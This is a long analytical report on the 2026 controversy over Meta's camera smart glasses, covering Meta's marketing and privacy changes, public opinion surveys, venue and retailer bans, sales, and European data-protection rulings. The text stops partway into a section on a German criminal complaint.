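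Jenner's involvement did not calm the critics who wrote about the campaign. 404 Media's writer said the glasses were "giving me the creeps". Stereogum's *Ninajirachi Soundtracks Kylie Jenner Meta AI Glasses Campaign* (2026) begins "Well, this sucks" and seems more critical of the musician Ninajirachi, for supplying the soundtrack, than of Jenner. Salon published *Kylie Jenner can't redeem AI glasses* (2026) two days later. These writers were unlikely customers, and their dislike doesn't show how Jenner's fans reacted. But Meta knew about this kind of response before it went ahead with Lisa.

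### Why some glasses lost the Ray-Ban name

The June models also dropped the Ray-Ban name, which Pero (2026) called noteworthy in *Meta's New AI Smart Glasses Drop Ray-Ban Branding and Add Kylie Jenner*. The change is better evidence against an image campaign than for one. Most people like Ray-Ban and many distrust Meta, as Pero pointed out in another article that day. A company worried mainly about its image would have kept its partner's name on the frame and left its own in small print.

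Meta's executives said the reason was price. The new line started at $299, about $80 less than the cheapest second-generation Ray-Ban Meta. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, told Bloomberg that the company had looked for a cheaper brand among its partners and "didn't really find one", according to Quartz (2026). Himel told Song that EssilorLuxottica does own cheaper brands, but they are not well known. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told CNN that reaching more people depended on price as well as style, and told TechRadar that Meta wanted to reach every corner of the market.

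This explanation is convincing for the line as a whole but fits the Jenner pair less well. That pair cost $399, $20 more than the cheapest Ray-Ban Meta at the time, so a low price can't be why it lacks the Ray-Ban name. Perhaps Meta wanted one name for the whole line, or Jenner's name made a second famous brand unnecessary.

Song also considered and rejected a less flattering explanation, that EssilorLuxottica wanted to distance itself from Meta. The eyewear company's name is still inside the arm, but in letters so small that Song found them hard to read in dim light.

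### What executives had said about social norms

Pero's case depends partly on a change in Meta's attitude. At Connect 2025, Meta executive Chris Cox had predicted that "social norms" would form, which left the privacy problem to the public.

Bosworth made a similar argument to reporters at a question-and-answer session on the new Meta Glasses in June 2026, recalling the controversy over the first camera phones and saying there was "this social learning thing that has to happen". Bosworth added that Meta tried to be open about what the glasses could do and to make people near the wearer comfortable too.

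In *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, Pero (2026) took this to mean "it's on you". Pero partly agreed, since no company can create a consensus by itself, but thought Meta could have done much more with glasses it had helped design.

Cox and Bosworth may well be right that norms will form, but they seem to have assumed that the norms would favour the glasses. Norms can also go the other way, as they did when Google sold Google Glass, a head-worn computer with a camera, in 2013 and the public rejected it. A pub that turns away people in camera glasses is also taking part in social learning. Song raised another weakness in the comparison with phones when Himel used it the same week. People put up with the loss of privacy because phones were so obviously useful, but smart glasses do not yet have a use like that.

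Himel otherwise sounded quite different from Bosworth. Himel told Song that Meta knew people were tampering with the glasses, that misuse had grown as they became more popular, and that updates would come "really soon". If people around the wearer weren't comfortable, Himel said, "we wouldn't have a business anymore". Himel also worried about customers who paid for glasses and then found them banned in public places. Another worry was that rules differ from state to state, which keeps Meta from building one product for everyone. Meta wanted to join discussions about these rules and "steer them" towards consistency.

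Himel gave a commercial reason for caring what bystanders think, which is easier to believe than a general statement of concern. This is probably the best evidence for Pero's view from anyone at Meta, but the September article doesn't use it. A company spokesperson made a milder version of Himel's point to Quiroz-Gutierrez in July.

However, the remarks don't show that Meta changed its mind between one Connect and the next. Bosworth and Himel spoke within days of each other, and Bosworth was still blaming a small number of bad actors shortly before the keynote. The two executives were probably stressing different things because they have different jobs. Himel runs the wearables business, which a ban would affect first.

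### Whether the audio glasses came out because of the backlash

Each piece of Pero's evidence supports the argument only if Meta would have been less likely to do the same thing without a backlash. The audio glasses are rather weak evidence, because Zuckerberg and Greengart both say Meta began work on them well before the backlash.

Pero answers by pointing to the timing of the release. But Connect takes place every year, and Meta also released its second-generation Ray-Bans in September 2025. A September release leaves time to stock shops for the Christmas season, which Greengart considers important because people should be delighted to get smart glasses as a present and "not horrified". If a camera-free pair was ready in 2026, Meta would very likely have presented it at Connect even if nobody had complained.

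Still, a company can start a product for one reason and present it for another. Before the event, The Information's *Meta to Launch Camera-Free Smart Glasses Amid Mounting Privacy Concerns* cited people familiar with Meta's plans and reported that the company was expanding its range "amid privacy concerns" about the cameras. "Amid" connects the glasses to the concerns without stating that one caused the other, and it is unclear whether the sources or the reporters made that connection.

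Henderson (2026) was less cautious, stating the motive outright in the headline *Meta responds to smart glasses concerns by ditching the camera*. Schoon (2026) reported the same pair as ordinary product news in *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*. Neither headline is evidence of what Meta intended, and the agreement between Pero and Henderson shows mainly that the inference was easy to make.

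TechSpot observed that Meta drew little attention to the missing camera in the keynote. That also fits poorly with a campaign built around the camera's absence. The price fits poorly too, because Meta could have made the camera-free pair the cheapest in the range if its main aim had been to get cameras off people's faces.

### The privacy changes between June and September

Pero's June article gives a better way to judge whether Meta had changed. Pero complained that the new glasses had arrived without better protection against tampering, an optional camera cover, or a different approach to users' data. Three months later, Meta had acted on most of these complaints.

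| Missing in June, according to Pero | Meta's position after Connect |
|---|---|
| Better protection against tampering with the recording light | An update announced in July, and another for older models announced at Connect |
| An optional cover for the camera | No cover, but a separate model without a camera |
| A different approach to users' data | An opt-out from AI training on visual data, and Private Processing announced but not released |

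The change that Pero describes in September is real, and quite fast for a company of Meta's size, but it began before Connect, which looks like one stage in a response that had been going on all summer. Himel had promised the updates in June, before the Jenner glasses had been on sale long enough to cause much of a reaction. The marketing trade press was discussing Meta's reply by early August, when MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (2026) appeared.

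Private Processing, one of the measures in the table, gives Pero's case mixed support. Meta presented the WhatsApp version almost a year before the interviews with workers in Nairobi appeared, so the system can't have started as a response to them. Meta also has a business reason to bring it to the glasses. Pero accepts that some people would refuse to use Muse without it, and this would be true even if they had never heard the phrase "pervert glasses".

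On the other hand, Meta announced the system for its glasses long before it was ready. Owners could not use it yet, but the company could mention it to people who asked about privacy. The timing is a reasonable ground for suspecting a public-relations motive, but a weak one, because technology companies often preview unfinished features at developer conferences. Meta also explained the system on its engineering blog, where security specialists are far more likely to read about it than people who are nervous about a stranger's glasses.

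The opt-out from AI training on visual data is better evidence of pressure on Meta than anything in Pero's article, which doesn't mention it. Meta loses training footage whenever an owner changes the setting, and a company that gives up something it wants is probably under pressure. But that pressure may not have come from public opinion. Owners had been suing Meta over human review since March, and its lawyers had good reason to want a clear way for people to refuse. "Feeling the heat" would describe legal pressure too, but a change made because of lawsuits is not quite a public-relations campaign.

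### The choice of two women

Pero's suggestion about Jenner and Lisa is the most original part of the article but also the hardest to support, because both women have obvious commercial value. Lisa has more followers than most countries have people, and she already represents luxury brands. Jenner has built businesses on her own name, and her glasses sell for $100 more than similar pairs without it. A fashion company with no image problem would have gladly hired either of them. Campbell (2026), in *Meta's next smart glasses collab is with Blackpink's Lisa*, presented the partnership simply as the next in a series.

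Meta had used celebrities before, including men. Its Super Bowl advertisement for the Ray-Ban glasses in February 2025 starred the actors Chris Hemsworth and Chris Pratt, along with Kris Jenner, Kylie's mother. The later partnership could reflect a shift from mostly men to women, which would fit Pero's theory, but Meta could equally have returned to a family it had already worked with. Two partnerships are too few to tell which explanation is right.

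The dates also fit the theory poorly. The backlash grew sharply only after Jenner's glasses came out, and Meta must have negotiated with her and designed the frame well before that. Zuckerberg's argument about development time therefore applies to her glasses as much as to the audio pair. But serious reports of men filming women had appeared in October 2025 and January 2026, so Meta could have had the problem in mind while planning the campaign. Meta had certainly heard the nickname before the launch with Lisa, though perhaps not before it signed her.

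Another problem with the advertising is that it shows women choosing what to film, as Jenner does, while the complaints come from women who had no say in being filmed, like the woman on the beach whose video ended up on Instagram. W also introduced Lisa's collaboration as an invitation to see the world from her point of view. To address the complaint, an advertisement would have to show someone who is comfortable being looked at by a stranger in camera glasses, and Meta hasn't made one.

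The partnerships could still help Meta's image in the way Pero suggests, whether or not anyone at Meta planned it. "Pervert glasses" is an insult to the wearer, and it depends on people picturing a certain kind of man. If they start to picture Lisa and her fans, the insult will sound less apt, even though women in the street will be no safer than before. The early reaction to Jenner doesn't suggest that this had happened by the summer.

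### More cameras on the same day

The most obvious objection to Pero's reading is that Meta launched dozens of models with cameras, alongside two styles of audio glasses, at an event supposedly meant to answer complaints about cameras. Greengart counted a new Aviator and a new colour for Jenner's frame among the additions, and wrote that anyone who wanted a camera had "plenty" to choose from.

Meta also paired its celebrity partners with the camera glasses. Lisa's Adventurer and Capri, both from the Meta Glasses line, have built-in cameras, as does Jenner's pair, and neither woman has an edition of the camera-free Ray-Bans. Meta was therefore not retreating from the camera or steering its most fashionable customers away from it.

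It is less damaging to Pero's actual claim, which is about reassurance. A company that plans to sell far more camera glasses needs the public to accept them, so the expansion gives Meta a stronger reason to care about its image. On this view, the audio glasses and the opt-out make the brand look more considerate and the celebrities make it look more attractive, while Meta goes on selling cameras. Greengart describes the strategy more plainly, saying Meta was splitting the market by taking the cameras off some of its glasses to "see if that helps".

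### Other readings of the event

Greengart read Connect quite differently from Pero. For Greengart, the main theme was Muse, the AI agent that had surprised the industry earlier that month by being easy to use and free, and had topped Apple's App Store chart. Meta was also trying to get ahead of competitors. Google was preparing smart glasses with Samsung and with Xreal, and Apple was privately working on wearables. The Muse Charm would also reach the market before a device from OpenAI.

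Meta's effort to get its products on sale before Google's explains more of the announcements than Pero's article does. The Charm, the VR glasses, the hearing feature and the wider release of the display glasses have little to do with the fear of being filmed, and they took up too much of the keynote for it to have been "all about public perception". Pero's explanation works better for the opt-out and the security design, which Meta didn't need in order to release its products first.

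Greengart doesn't reject the privacy reading. The summary of the Techsponential report calls glasses without cameras "Meta's answer to privacy concerns", though the text says Meta started work on them for other reasons. Both can be true if Meta later used a product it already had to address those concerns.

No published report seems to include a document or an insider's account that settles how much the public's reaction influenced the plans for Connect. The closest evidence is the 2025 memo on facial recognition, quoted by EFF in an appeal for members, which proposed a launch while critics were busy elsewhere. It shows that someone at Meta had considered critics when planning a release, so Pero's suspicion is plausible. But the memo is about a different feature, and its author wanted to avoid critics' attention, whereas Pero thinks Meta was trying to win people over at Connect.

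Greengart thought Meta still had a lot to do if its aim was to reassure people. It needed to explain its systems fully and ensure that the glasses can't record when nobody is wearing them or without notifying people nearby, and that neither Meta nor its contractors can view the footage. Greengart suggested that Meta follow the example of Apple's watch, which uses recordings only as background for AI and never lets a person see them. Meta couldn't do this for holiday videos, which owners buy the glasses to make, but it could for the pictures the glasses take when a wearer asks the assistant a question.

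## Public opinion, private bans and sales

Most surveys about smart glasses date from before Connect, when large majorities in France and the United States already had doubts. These surveys serve mainly as a baseline for judging whether the image campaign improved people's opinion of the product.

### Surveys before Connect

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, surveyed a representative sample of 2,128 adults in France online between 22 and 29 January 2026. It reported in June that 67% thought smart glasses posed a risk to people's privacy (*Smart glasses: the CNIL calls for vigilance*, 2026). Respondents worried about consent, what happens to the data, and misuse of their images with AI, for instance in deepfakes. The announcement doesn't include the exact question, so it is hard to tell how much the wording affected the answers.

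The survey ended two weeks before The New York Times reported on Meta's facial recognition plans and a month before the interviews with Sama's workers in Nairobi appeared. Most French people already saw a risk before those stories, though the coverage may have made them more uneasy.

Security.org surveyed 1,096 American adults from 15 to 18 July, about a week after Meta announced its update against tampering with the recording light. The sample matched the national population in sex, age and race. According to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, 72% were at least somewhat worried that someone would secretly record them in public. Only 19% trusted manufacturers to follow good privacy practices, while 60% distrusted them.

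In the same survey, 85% of respondents favoured a law requiring smart glasses to show a visual signal while recording. Meta's camera glasses already have a light that does this, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept the glasses if such a law passed. Some respondents may not have known about the light, and others may have wanted a better one.

The surveys behind the French 67% and the American 72% took place in different countries and asked about different things, so comparing them cannot show whether worry grew between January and July. Someone can think that smart glasses are a risk to privacy in general without worrying much about secret filming in their own street.

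In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 7,972 British adults how interested they were in buying and using smart glasses, which it described as eyewear that can display directions or messages and handle calls and audio. The description didn't mention a camera. If YouGov listed the answers in the usual order, 22% were very or fairly interested and 49% were not interested at all. Many people therefore didn't want smart glasses even without being reminded of the privacy problem.

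### A question repeated after Connect

YouGov (2026) published a question on 3 March 2026 about whether people would support a ban on wearing smart glasses in public, which it defined as internet-connected glasses with a built-in camera. It published the same question again on 3 December, as *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026). Comparing the two results on YouGov's website would show whether British support for a ban rose or fell over those nine months.

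Even a large change in support for a ban between March and December would be weak evidence of Connect's effect, because in that period Meta launched the Kylie Jenner glasses, the backlash grew online, and campaigners and regulators across Europe took up the issue. Support could rise even though Meta's campaign might have limited the increase, or fall simply because people had become used to the glasses.

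To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would have needed to survey the same people in mid-September and October, then compare those who had heard about the new products with those who hadn't. Security.org calls its July survey a first wave that it intends to build on. A second wave with the same questions would at least show how American opinion had changed since July, but it would still be difficult to separate Connect's effect from that of other events.

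Petitions are a rougher sign that opposition was growing before Connect. In Britain, a petition for a ban closed in April 2026 with 765 signatures, according to UK Parliament. A later one by Guy Holder, *Introduce an immediate ban on the sale and promotion of smart glasses*, had 8,279 before the event. The increase probably reflects wider awareness, but a petition's total also depends on who shares it. Neither petition had reached the 10,000 signatures that require the government to respond.

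### What wearers and bystanders changed

Few people seem to have changed their behaviour because of the glasses. In security.org's survey, 8% of adults said they had, rising to 15% among those under 30. Some described dressing more conservatively, wearing a mask in crowds or ordering lenses with a coating meant to defeat facial recognition. One woman said the sense of being watched was making her "increasingly agoraphobic". In August, Fortune (2026) described other tactics, including software, physical tricks and a joke about singing Disney songs, presumably so that a copyright claim would take the video down.

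Danielle, a travel host in Florida, was one of the owners Bell interviewed for Engadget in July. She had read about contractors viewing intimate footage, and reports of men filming themselves harassing women convinced her to stop using her glasses. "I wouldn't feel comfortable around somebody wearing them," she said, so she didn't expect others to feel comfortable around her.

Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, received a pair of the glasses as a gift and had never worn them outside his home, mainly because he feared people would call him a creep. Martino Wong, a technology enthusiast, still wore his but sometimes folded them and hung them on his shirt in crowded places to show that he wasn't using them. A photographer named Jeremy wore his as often as before but had switched off cloud uploads and chosen the strictest privacy settings he could.

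The fifth interviewee, the video producer Will Kujawa, didn't own the glasses yet. When he posted online about buying a pair with prescription lenses, he was "blown away by how mean some of the people were". He still thought he might buy them for work, but planned to carry ordinary glasses as a backup.

None of the five had heard an unpleasant comment in person. Their caution came from what they had read, much of it on social media, where some people wrote that wearers deserved a punch in the face. However, 20% of the 103 owners in security.org's survey, or about 21 people, said somebody had reacted negatively to them in public. That is a small group, but it suggests that owners sometimes face hostility in person. Bell chose people who had something to say about the backlash, so the interviews are better evidence of why owners change their habits than of how many do.

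The history of Google Glass is a reason to be cautious about stories of hostility toward people who wear smart glasses. In *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, Novak (2026) found a few physical confrontations but no proper punch, although people now remember strangers regularly punching wearers in 2014. People did dislike Glass, and some bars banned it in 2013, before its official release.

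### Lorde's criticism

During her set at the Mad Cool festival in Madrid in early July 2026, the singer Lorde complained that it was becoming harder to know what was real and that people couldn't tell ordinary sunglasses from smart ones. "Don't get the glasses," she said. "Not sexy." Reeves (2026), in *Lorde Told a Meta-Sponsored Festival Crowd to Skip the Glasses*, quotes a ruder version of her advice and treats the backlash as a cultural problem for Meta.

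Lorde's first point is the usual complaint from bystanders. Her second could be more awkward for Meta, which had just hired Kylie Jenner to make the glasses fashionable, because wearers who think privacy fears are exaggerated may still not want to look unattractive. Social Media Today doubted that one musician's remarks marked a major shift, but thought they could be an early sign of the glasses becoming uncool. There is no evidence that her remarks affected sales.

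### Venues that banned the glasses

Venue owners have a simpler remedy than bystanders because they can require visitors to leave the glasses off as a condition of entry. By 21 August 2026, schools, restaurants, entertainment venues and some courts had begun to do this, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Wetherspoon also restricted the glasses in its British pubs.

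The strictest of these private rules came from DEF CON, a hacker conference, which reportedly banned smart glasses from its 2026 event with no exceptions and told anyone with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear. About a quarter of the owners in security.org's survey used their smart glasses to correct their vision. Under such a rule, they would have to carry a second pair, as Kujawa intended to do.

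House rules let each place decide for itself, which may suit a public that doesn't agree on a general ban. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran deliberative polls on AI wearables in the United States and India, with participants discussing the subject before giving their views. American participants favoured letting individuals choose how they use wearables, but also supported giving workplaces and schools the main authority over use on their premises. Indian participants slightly preferred that governments set the rules for public spaces.

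*The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), an interview study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also treats acceptance as depending on the place and the wearer's intent. A venue can put a ban on a sign at the door, but staff still can't tell from it who intends to film, and many will struggle to recognise the glasses. More venues may introduce bans anyway, since Soares reports that the Dutch data protection authority urged owners in November to ban camera glasses through house rules.

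### Hans Anders stops selling them

On 2 October, nine days after Zuckerberg's keynote, Hans Anders, one of the largest Dutch eyewear chains, suspended sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium. It cited the "ongoing public and political debate" about smart glasses and questions about the conditions for using them, according to Reuters' *Hans Anders halts Meta smart glasses sales over privacy concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Dutch eyewear giant becomes first retailer to halt Meta Ray-ban sales* puts the number of shops at 400. It describes the chain as the first retailer to halt sales, while Reuters called the move one of the first of its kind by a retailer.

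Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hans Anders pulls Meta's Ray-Ban glasses from Dutch and Belgian stores* that the online shop Wehkamp had also paused sales. The parent company of Hans Anders said the chain would wait for the debate to end before deciding whether to sell the glasses again. This decision to wait does not amount to judging the product unacceptable, and a retailer may also want to avoid stock it might have to withdraw.

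The decision came after the Dutch newspaper AD reported on strangers filming people, mostly women, without their knowledge. In the same week, the consumer group Consumentenbond threatened to take Meta to court. The group showed in a video test that a sticker could hide the recording light from the front while letting in enough light from the side to keep the camera working. Meta responded to the chain's decision by repeating the claim Consumentenbond had just disputed, that its cameras stop if someone covers the light.

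Hans Anders is probably the clearest case of a business with a commercial interest in the glasses remaining unconvinced after Connect. But the pressure on the chain came mostly from the Netherlands, and Meta's announcements in California did little to address a local newspaper story or a threatened lawsuit. It is also unclear whether the chain would have stocked the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which has no camera and reached shops 11 days later.

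### Sales

Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of co-branded glasses in 2025, according to Bell. Meta announced in 2026, before the summer backlash, that sales had more than tripled in a year. These figures show that the business was growing quickly when the criticism intensified, but not whether the criticism slowed that growth.

Later statements about sales are vaguer. Ars Technica wrote in August that demand was exploding, and a Meta spokesperson said after the Hans Anders decision that the glasses "continue to be very popular". KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report of 12 November, reports that smart glasses are still gaining popularity despite the privacy concerns. All this makes a collapse in sales unlikely, but growth could still be slower than Meta had hoped.

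Company results could not settle the question by early December, because the third quarter ended a week after Connect and the fourth was not over. The fourth-quarter figures will be hard to interpret because they will include Christmas shopping, a new generation of Ray-Bans and the first audio glasses. Google's rival glasses, due on 10 December, may also take some of Meta's customers for reasons unrelated to Meta's reputation.

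Price makes the backlash's effect on sales even harder to judge. Among Americans who were unlikely to buy smart glasses, 67% gave price as a reason and 56% gave privacy. Meta's June line lowered the starting price by about $80, so sales could have risen even if the backlash drove some buyers away.

Sales figures also include pairs that nobody wears. Danielle's glasses, which she called a "fancy paper weight", are in the total for the year she got them, and the pair that Eisenbarth keeps at home is counted too. Daily-use figures would show this kind of reaction much sooner than sales figures do.

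### Why sales and hostility can rise together

Meta needs only a small part of the public to buy its glasses. Security.org estimates that 5% of American adults, or about 13.4 million people, own a pair with a camera. This may be too high, since it rests on about 55 people in the sample and Meta's worldwide sales for 2025 were just over half of 13.4 million. But even if the estimate is right and ownership doubles to 10%, which would be an extraordinary year for Meta, 90% of adults would still not own a pair and could dislike the glasses as much as before.

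Those who want the glasses also differ from those who fear them most. YouGov found that 5% of American adults were considering buying smart glasses within a year, and that 65% of this group were men. Fewer than one in ten were over 55. In security.org's survey, women were consistently more worried than men:

| US adults, July 2026 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about secret recording | 78% | 65% |
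| Worried about facial recognition | 80% | 70% |
| Distrust manufacturers on privacy | 64% | 56% |
| Strongly favour a law requiring a recording signal | 71% | 55% |

Most men were worried too, so the difference is one of degree. The number of likely buyers also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Security.org found that 25% of people without smart glasses were at least slightly likely to buy a pair in the next year, five times the share YouGov found to be considering it. Being "slightly likely" to buy is a weak sign that someone will, and the site's estimate that as many as 64 million Americans could buy them within a year should not be read as a forecast.

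For many buyers, a large part of the glasses' appeal was the camera, the same feature that bystanders object to. When security.org asked owners what had mattered when they chose a pair, 52% said hands-free video, 48% said photos and 47% said audio, though the sample of owners was small and the gaps are narrow. Meta's spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby gave a different account in July, telling Fortune (2026) that people liked the glasses for music, live translation and phone calls, none of which requires filming anyone.

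Bystanders who object to the glasses but never wanted a pair can't lower sales by refusing to buy them. Their objections affect Meta only if venues ban the glasses, retailers drop them, governments act or wearers become embarrassed to use them. Higher sales may also increase the hostility, because more people will encounter strangers wearing cameras.

Owners and critics of the glasses overlap. Danielle owned a pair but would not have wanted to stand near another owner, and Jeremy said he totally understood the backlash. Security.org found that adults under 30 were the most likely to have changed their behaviour because of the glasses. Among people unlikely to buy a pair, the youngest were also the most likely to give privacy as a reason. Bruna likewise found that the positions of observer and observed were becoming more closely linked. If this continues, Meta will find it harder to keep its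 customers while ignoring the concerns of people who don't own the glasses.

### Blind and disabled wearers

For some blind people, hearing the glasses describe their surroundings is much more valuable than filming a holiday. A phone can also describe a room or a sign, but someone using a cane or a guide dog has only one hand free, and pointing a phone at something they can't see is awkward. Security.org's survey included an account of a blind man whose glasses narrated his surroundings.

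The survey also suggests that interest in these uses goes beyond current owners. Only 8% of owners, about eight people, said that support for low vision, blindness or hearing loss had mattered when they bought their glasses, but 18% of non-owners found it appealing. Neither figure measures how much this support helps a person who uses it, who may, for example, become able to shop alone.

People with hearing loss could in principle use the camera-free glasses, but blind wearers need the camera, which may capture people nearby without their consent. The CNIL accepts that smart glasses may help disabled people but says this must not come at the expense of everyone's rights.

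A ban without exceptions, like DEF CON's, applies equally to a blind person using the glasses to find the exit and a man filming women for Instagram. A pub or school could instead exempt people who need the camera because of a disability. Staff would then have to ask wearers about disabilities that may not be visible, and other people would still see a camera pointed at them without knowing why.

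## Regulators, courts and legislators

A pub can turn away someone wearing camera glasses, but no one controls who enters a public street, so the law has to determine who is responsible for a recording made there. It could be the wearer, who chose when to film, or Meta, which designed the glasses and runs the AI assistant. In the European Union, this depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person, including a stranger's face or voice. The GDPR puts most of the duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data.

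One recording can have more than one controller. Suppose a mother on a tram films her daughter with camera glasses and catches a stranger sitting behind the girl. The mother decided to make the video, so she may be its controller. If she then asks Meta AI about a church outside the window and the stranger appears in that picture too, Meta may also be a controller because it analyses the picture to answer her.

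### The exemption for household use

The GDPR does not apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept a family album would have to follow rules written for companies. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026, gives two examples of exempt use: sharing a photo only with a relative or friend, and translating something for oneself in a private setting.

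The mother could therefore probably send the video to the girl's grandmother. The exemption wouldn't cover posting it on a public Instagram account, because the EU's Court of Justice doesn't treat publication to an unlimited audience as a household activity. For the same reason, the men who post pickup videos on public accounts can't rely on the exemption. Filming for work or politics isn't covered either.

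The main disagreement is over private filming in public places. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the pavement outside. Many regulators apply the same reasoning to wearable cameras. Luxembourg's data protection authority thinks the GDPR is likely to cover filming passers-by, and that a private person could have serious difficulty justifying it. The Hamburg authority compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone operating a body camera. It concluded that wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

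The German law firm Noerr argues the opposite in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. It reads the exemption's wording as depending on the purpose of a recording, not where it is made. Someone who films a holiday memory with glasses has the same purpose as someone using a phone. Noerr also points out that the Ryneš camera was fixed to a house and recorded everyone continuously, while a wearer films only now and then. The firm accepts that voyeuristic or targeted recordings of individuals are unacceptable with any device.

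This is a reasonable reading of Ryneš, since filming a carnival for thirty seconds intrudes much less than recording continuously. Noerr is less convincing when it presents Germany as an outlier among countries that prefer guidance to bans. Noerr itself notes in its comparison that the French regulator considers the glasses subject to the GDPR in principle, and Luxembourg's position is close to Hamburg's. In November the Dutch regulator advised people not to buy camera glasses, which goes further than guidance on careful use.

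A wearer who qualifies for the exemption can still break other laws. In Luxembourg, secretly recording someone in a place closed to the public can bring up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €5,000. The exemption protects only the wearer. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means of processing, so Meta has its own duties even when a wearer is filming for family.

### The duty to inform people nearby

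Controllers have to tell people what they are doing with their data. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority relied on a 2025 Court of Justice ruling about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority. The court held that a camera operator must tell people who is filming them, and why, while it is happening.

The recording light conveys much less than that. At best, the stranger on the tram learns that the camera is on, but not whether the woman will post the video or whether the picture is going to Meta. Luxembourg's authority says a light alone does not satisfy the GDPR. Hamburg's authority thought wearers who wanted valid consent would have to do more, such as announcing the recording aloud or wearing a visible sign, but few people would buy the glasses if they had to do that.

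Meta can't easily inform passers-by through a written privacy notice, because it has no contact with them. The EDPB wrote that notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). The EDPB suggested lights that work in more conditions, sounds, spoken commands, alerts on nearby phones and frames that look different from ordinary ones. It also warned that people could mistake a white LED for a reflection or sun glare.

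In 2015, an international working group made a similar proposal to phone alerts, suggesting that very small devices broadcast a signal, according to a 2026 compendium by the privacy regulators of the G7 countries. Phone alerts could reach someone who is looking the other way. But the EDPB's version would be opt-in, so it would warn only people who were already worried enough about smart glasses to switch it on.

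### Legitimate interest and AI training

A controller also needs a legal ground for using someone's data. Consent is the most obvious one, but it has to come first. The EDPB says that asking people after a recording would not produce valid consent, and Meta has no practical way to ask a stranger beforehand. Companies that train AI therefore often rely on "legitimate interest", which allows them to use data without consent under three conditions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set them out for training data collected from websites, and the same test applies to a picture from the tram:

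1. Meta needs a legitimate interest. Improving an AI model probably counts as one.
2. Using the data has to be necessary for that interest. Meta could argue that a model can't learn to describe a tram from pictures without passengers, while a critic could answer that blurred faces would often do.
3. The stranger's interests and rights must not outweigh Meta's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

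The Hamburg authority found that Meta's case usually fails the balancing test. A stranger who appears in a picture did not supply it, has no relationship with Meta and can't object before the company receives it. Some of the data may also become embedded in the model, where it is very hard to remove.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne allowed Meta to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interest. Hamburg considers that case too different for the ruling to apply. The people in the Cologne case had Meta accounts, had made their posts public, and could object after Meta's information campaigns, while a tram passenger has done nothing comparable.

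The EDPB took a position similar to Hamburg's, but more cautious. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, quotes its view that legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. The board linked this difficulty to how little bystanders currently know about the recording, so the balancing test might favor Meta if people nearby reliably understood that they were being recorded.

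Hamburg was more open to legitimate interest for blind wearers, who use the assistant to find their way and take part in social life. Their interest could outweigh a bystander's in some cases, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable. That argument supports describing a room to the wearer much more than it supports training a commercial model on the same picture afterwards.

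Hamburg concluded that wearers lose the household exemption while the AI training setting is on, because their pictures then serve a company's purpose as well as a private one. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers, and each needs a legal basis. A wearer could therefore take on legal duties because of a setting she never looked at. European users have been able to object to AI training since 2025, and the opt-out for visual data that Meta announced at Connect may make it easier for wearers to stay within the exemption, though the people they film still depend on them to use it.

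### The European Data Protection Board's statement

On 13 October, the EDPB wrote that companies acting as controllers "should not rely on the users' actions to meet their own GDPR obligations". In its press release, the EDPB applied this to both the maker of the glasses and the provider of a linked app or service.

Earlier guidance had emphasized the wearer's responsibility more. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed in the summer of 2026 that the Norwegian and French regulators largely relied on citizens to behave well. UODO, the Polish regulator, reminds wearers that they are legally responsible for unlawfully collecting or sharing other people's data. Under the EDPB's approach, wearers keep these responsibilities, but Meta can't answer a complaint about its own processing by pointing to the advice it gave its customers.

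That is awkward for Meta's opt-out, which protects a bystander only if the wearer changes a setting. The anti-tampering update fits the EDPB's approach better because it works whether or not the wearer wants it to, and the board asked for cameras that can't record when something covers the light. Private Processing might not change who is responsible, because the legal test is who decides the purpose and means of the processing. Meta could therefore remain a controller for pictures it can't view.

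The EDPB's eight-page statement, which it called preliminary, does not bind any company or name a manufacturer. The headline of Agence France-Presse's report in Digital Journal, *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording* (2026), makes the statement sound like a new rule. The GDPR's duty to inform people is binding, but the particular lights, sounds and designs in the statement are suggestions.

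Enforcement will depend heavily on Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Meta in the EU. The commission and Italy's regulator both questioned the company about its first smart glasses in 2021. Hamburg's findings put pressure on Meta, but virtual.reality.news points out that they come from a regional body. The EDPB's statement would matter far more than its legal status suggests if the Irish commission adopted its reasoning in a formal decision.

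*Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* reports that a Meta spokesperson, asked for comment on privacy concerns in Europe, only referred to a statement from EssilorLuxottica. In it, the company said it worked with the authorities to protect privacy and set new industry standards.

### HateAid's criminal complaint

On 12 August HateAid, the German non-profit that surveyed people about the recording light, announced a criminal complaint to the cybercrime prosecutors in Frankfurt. The complaint is against the managements of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, as well as the retailers Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt.

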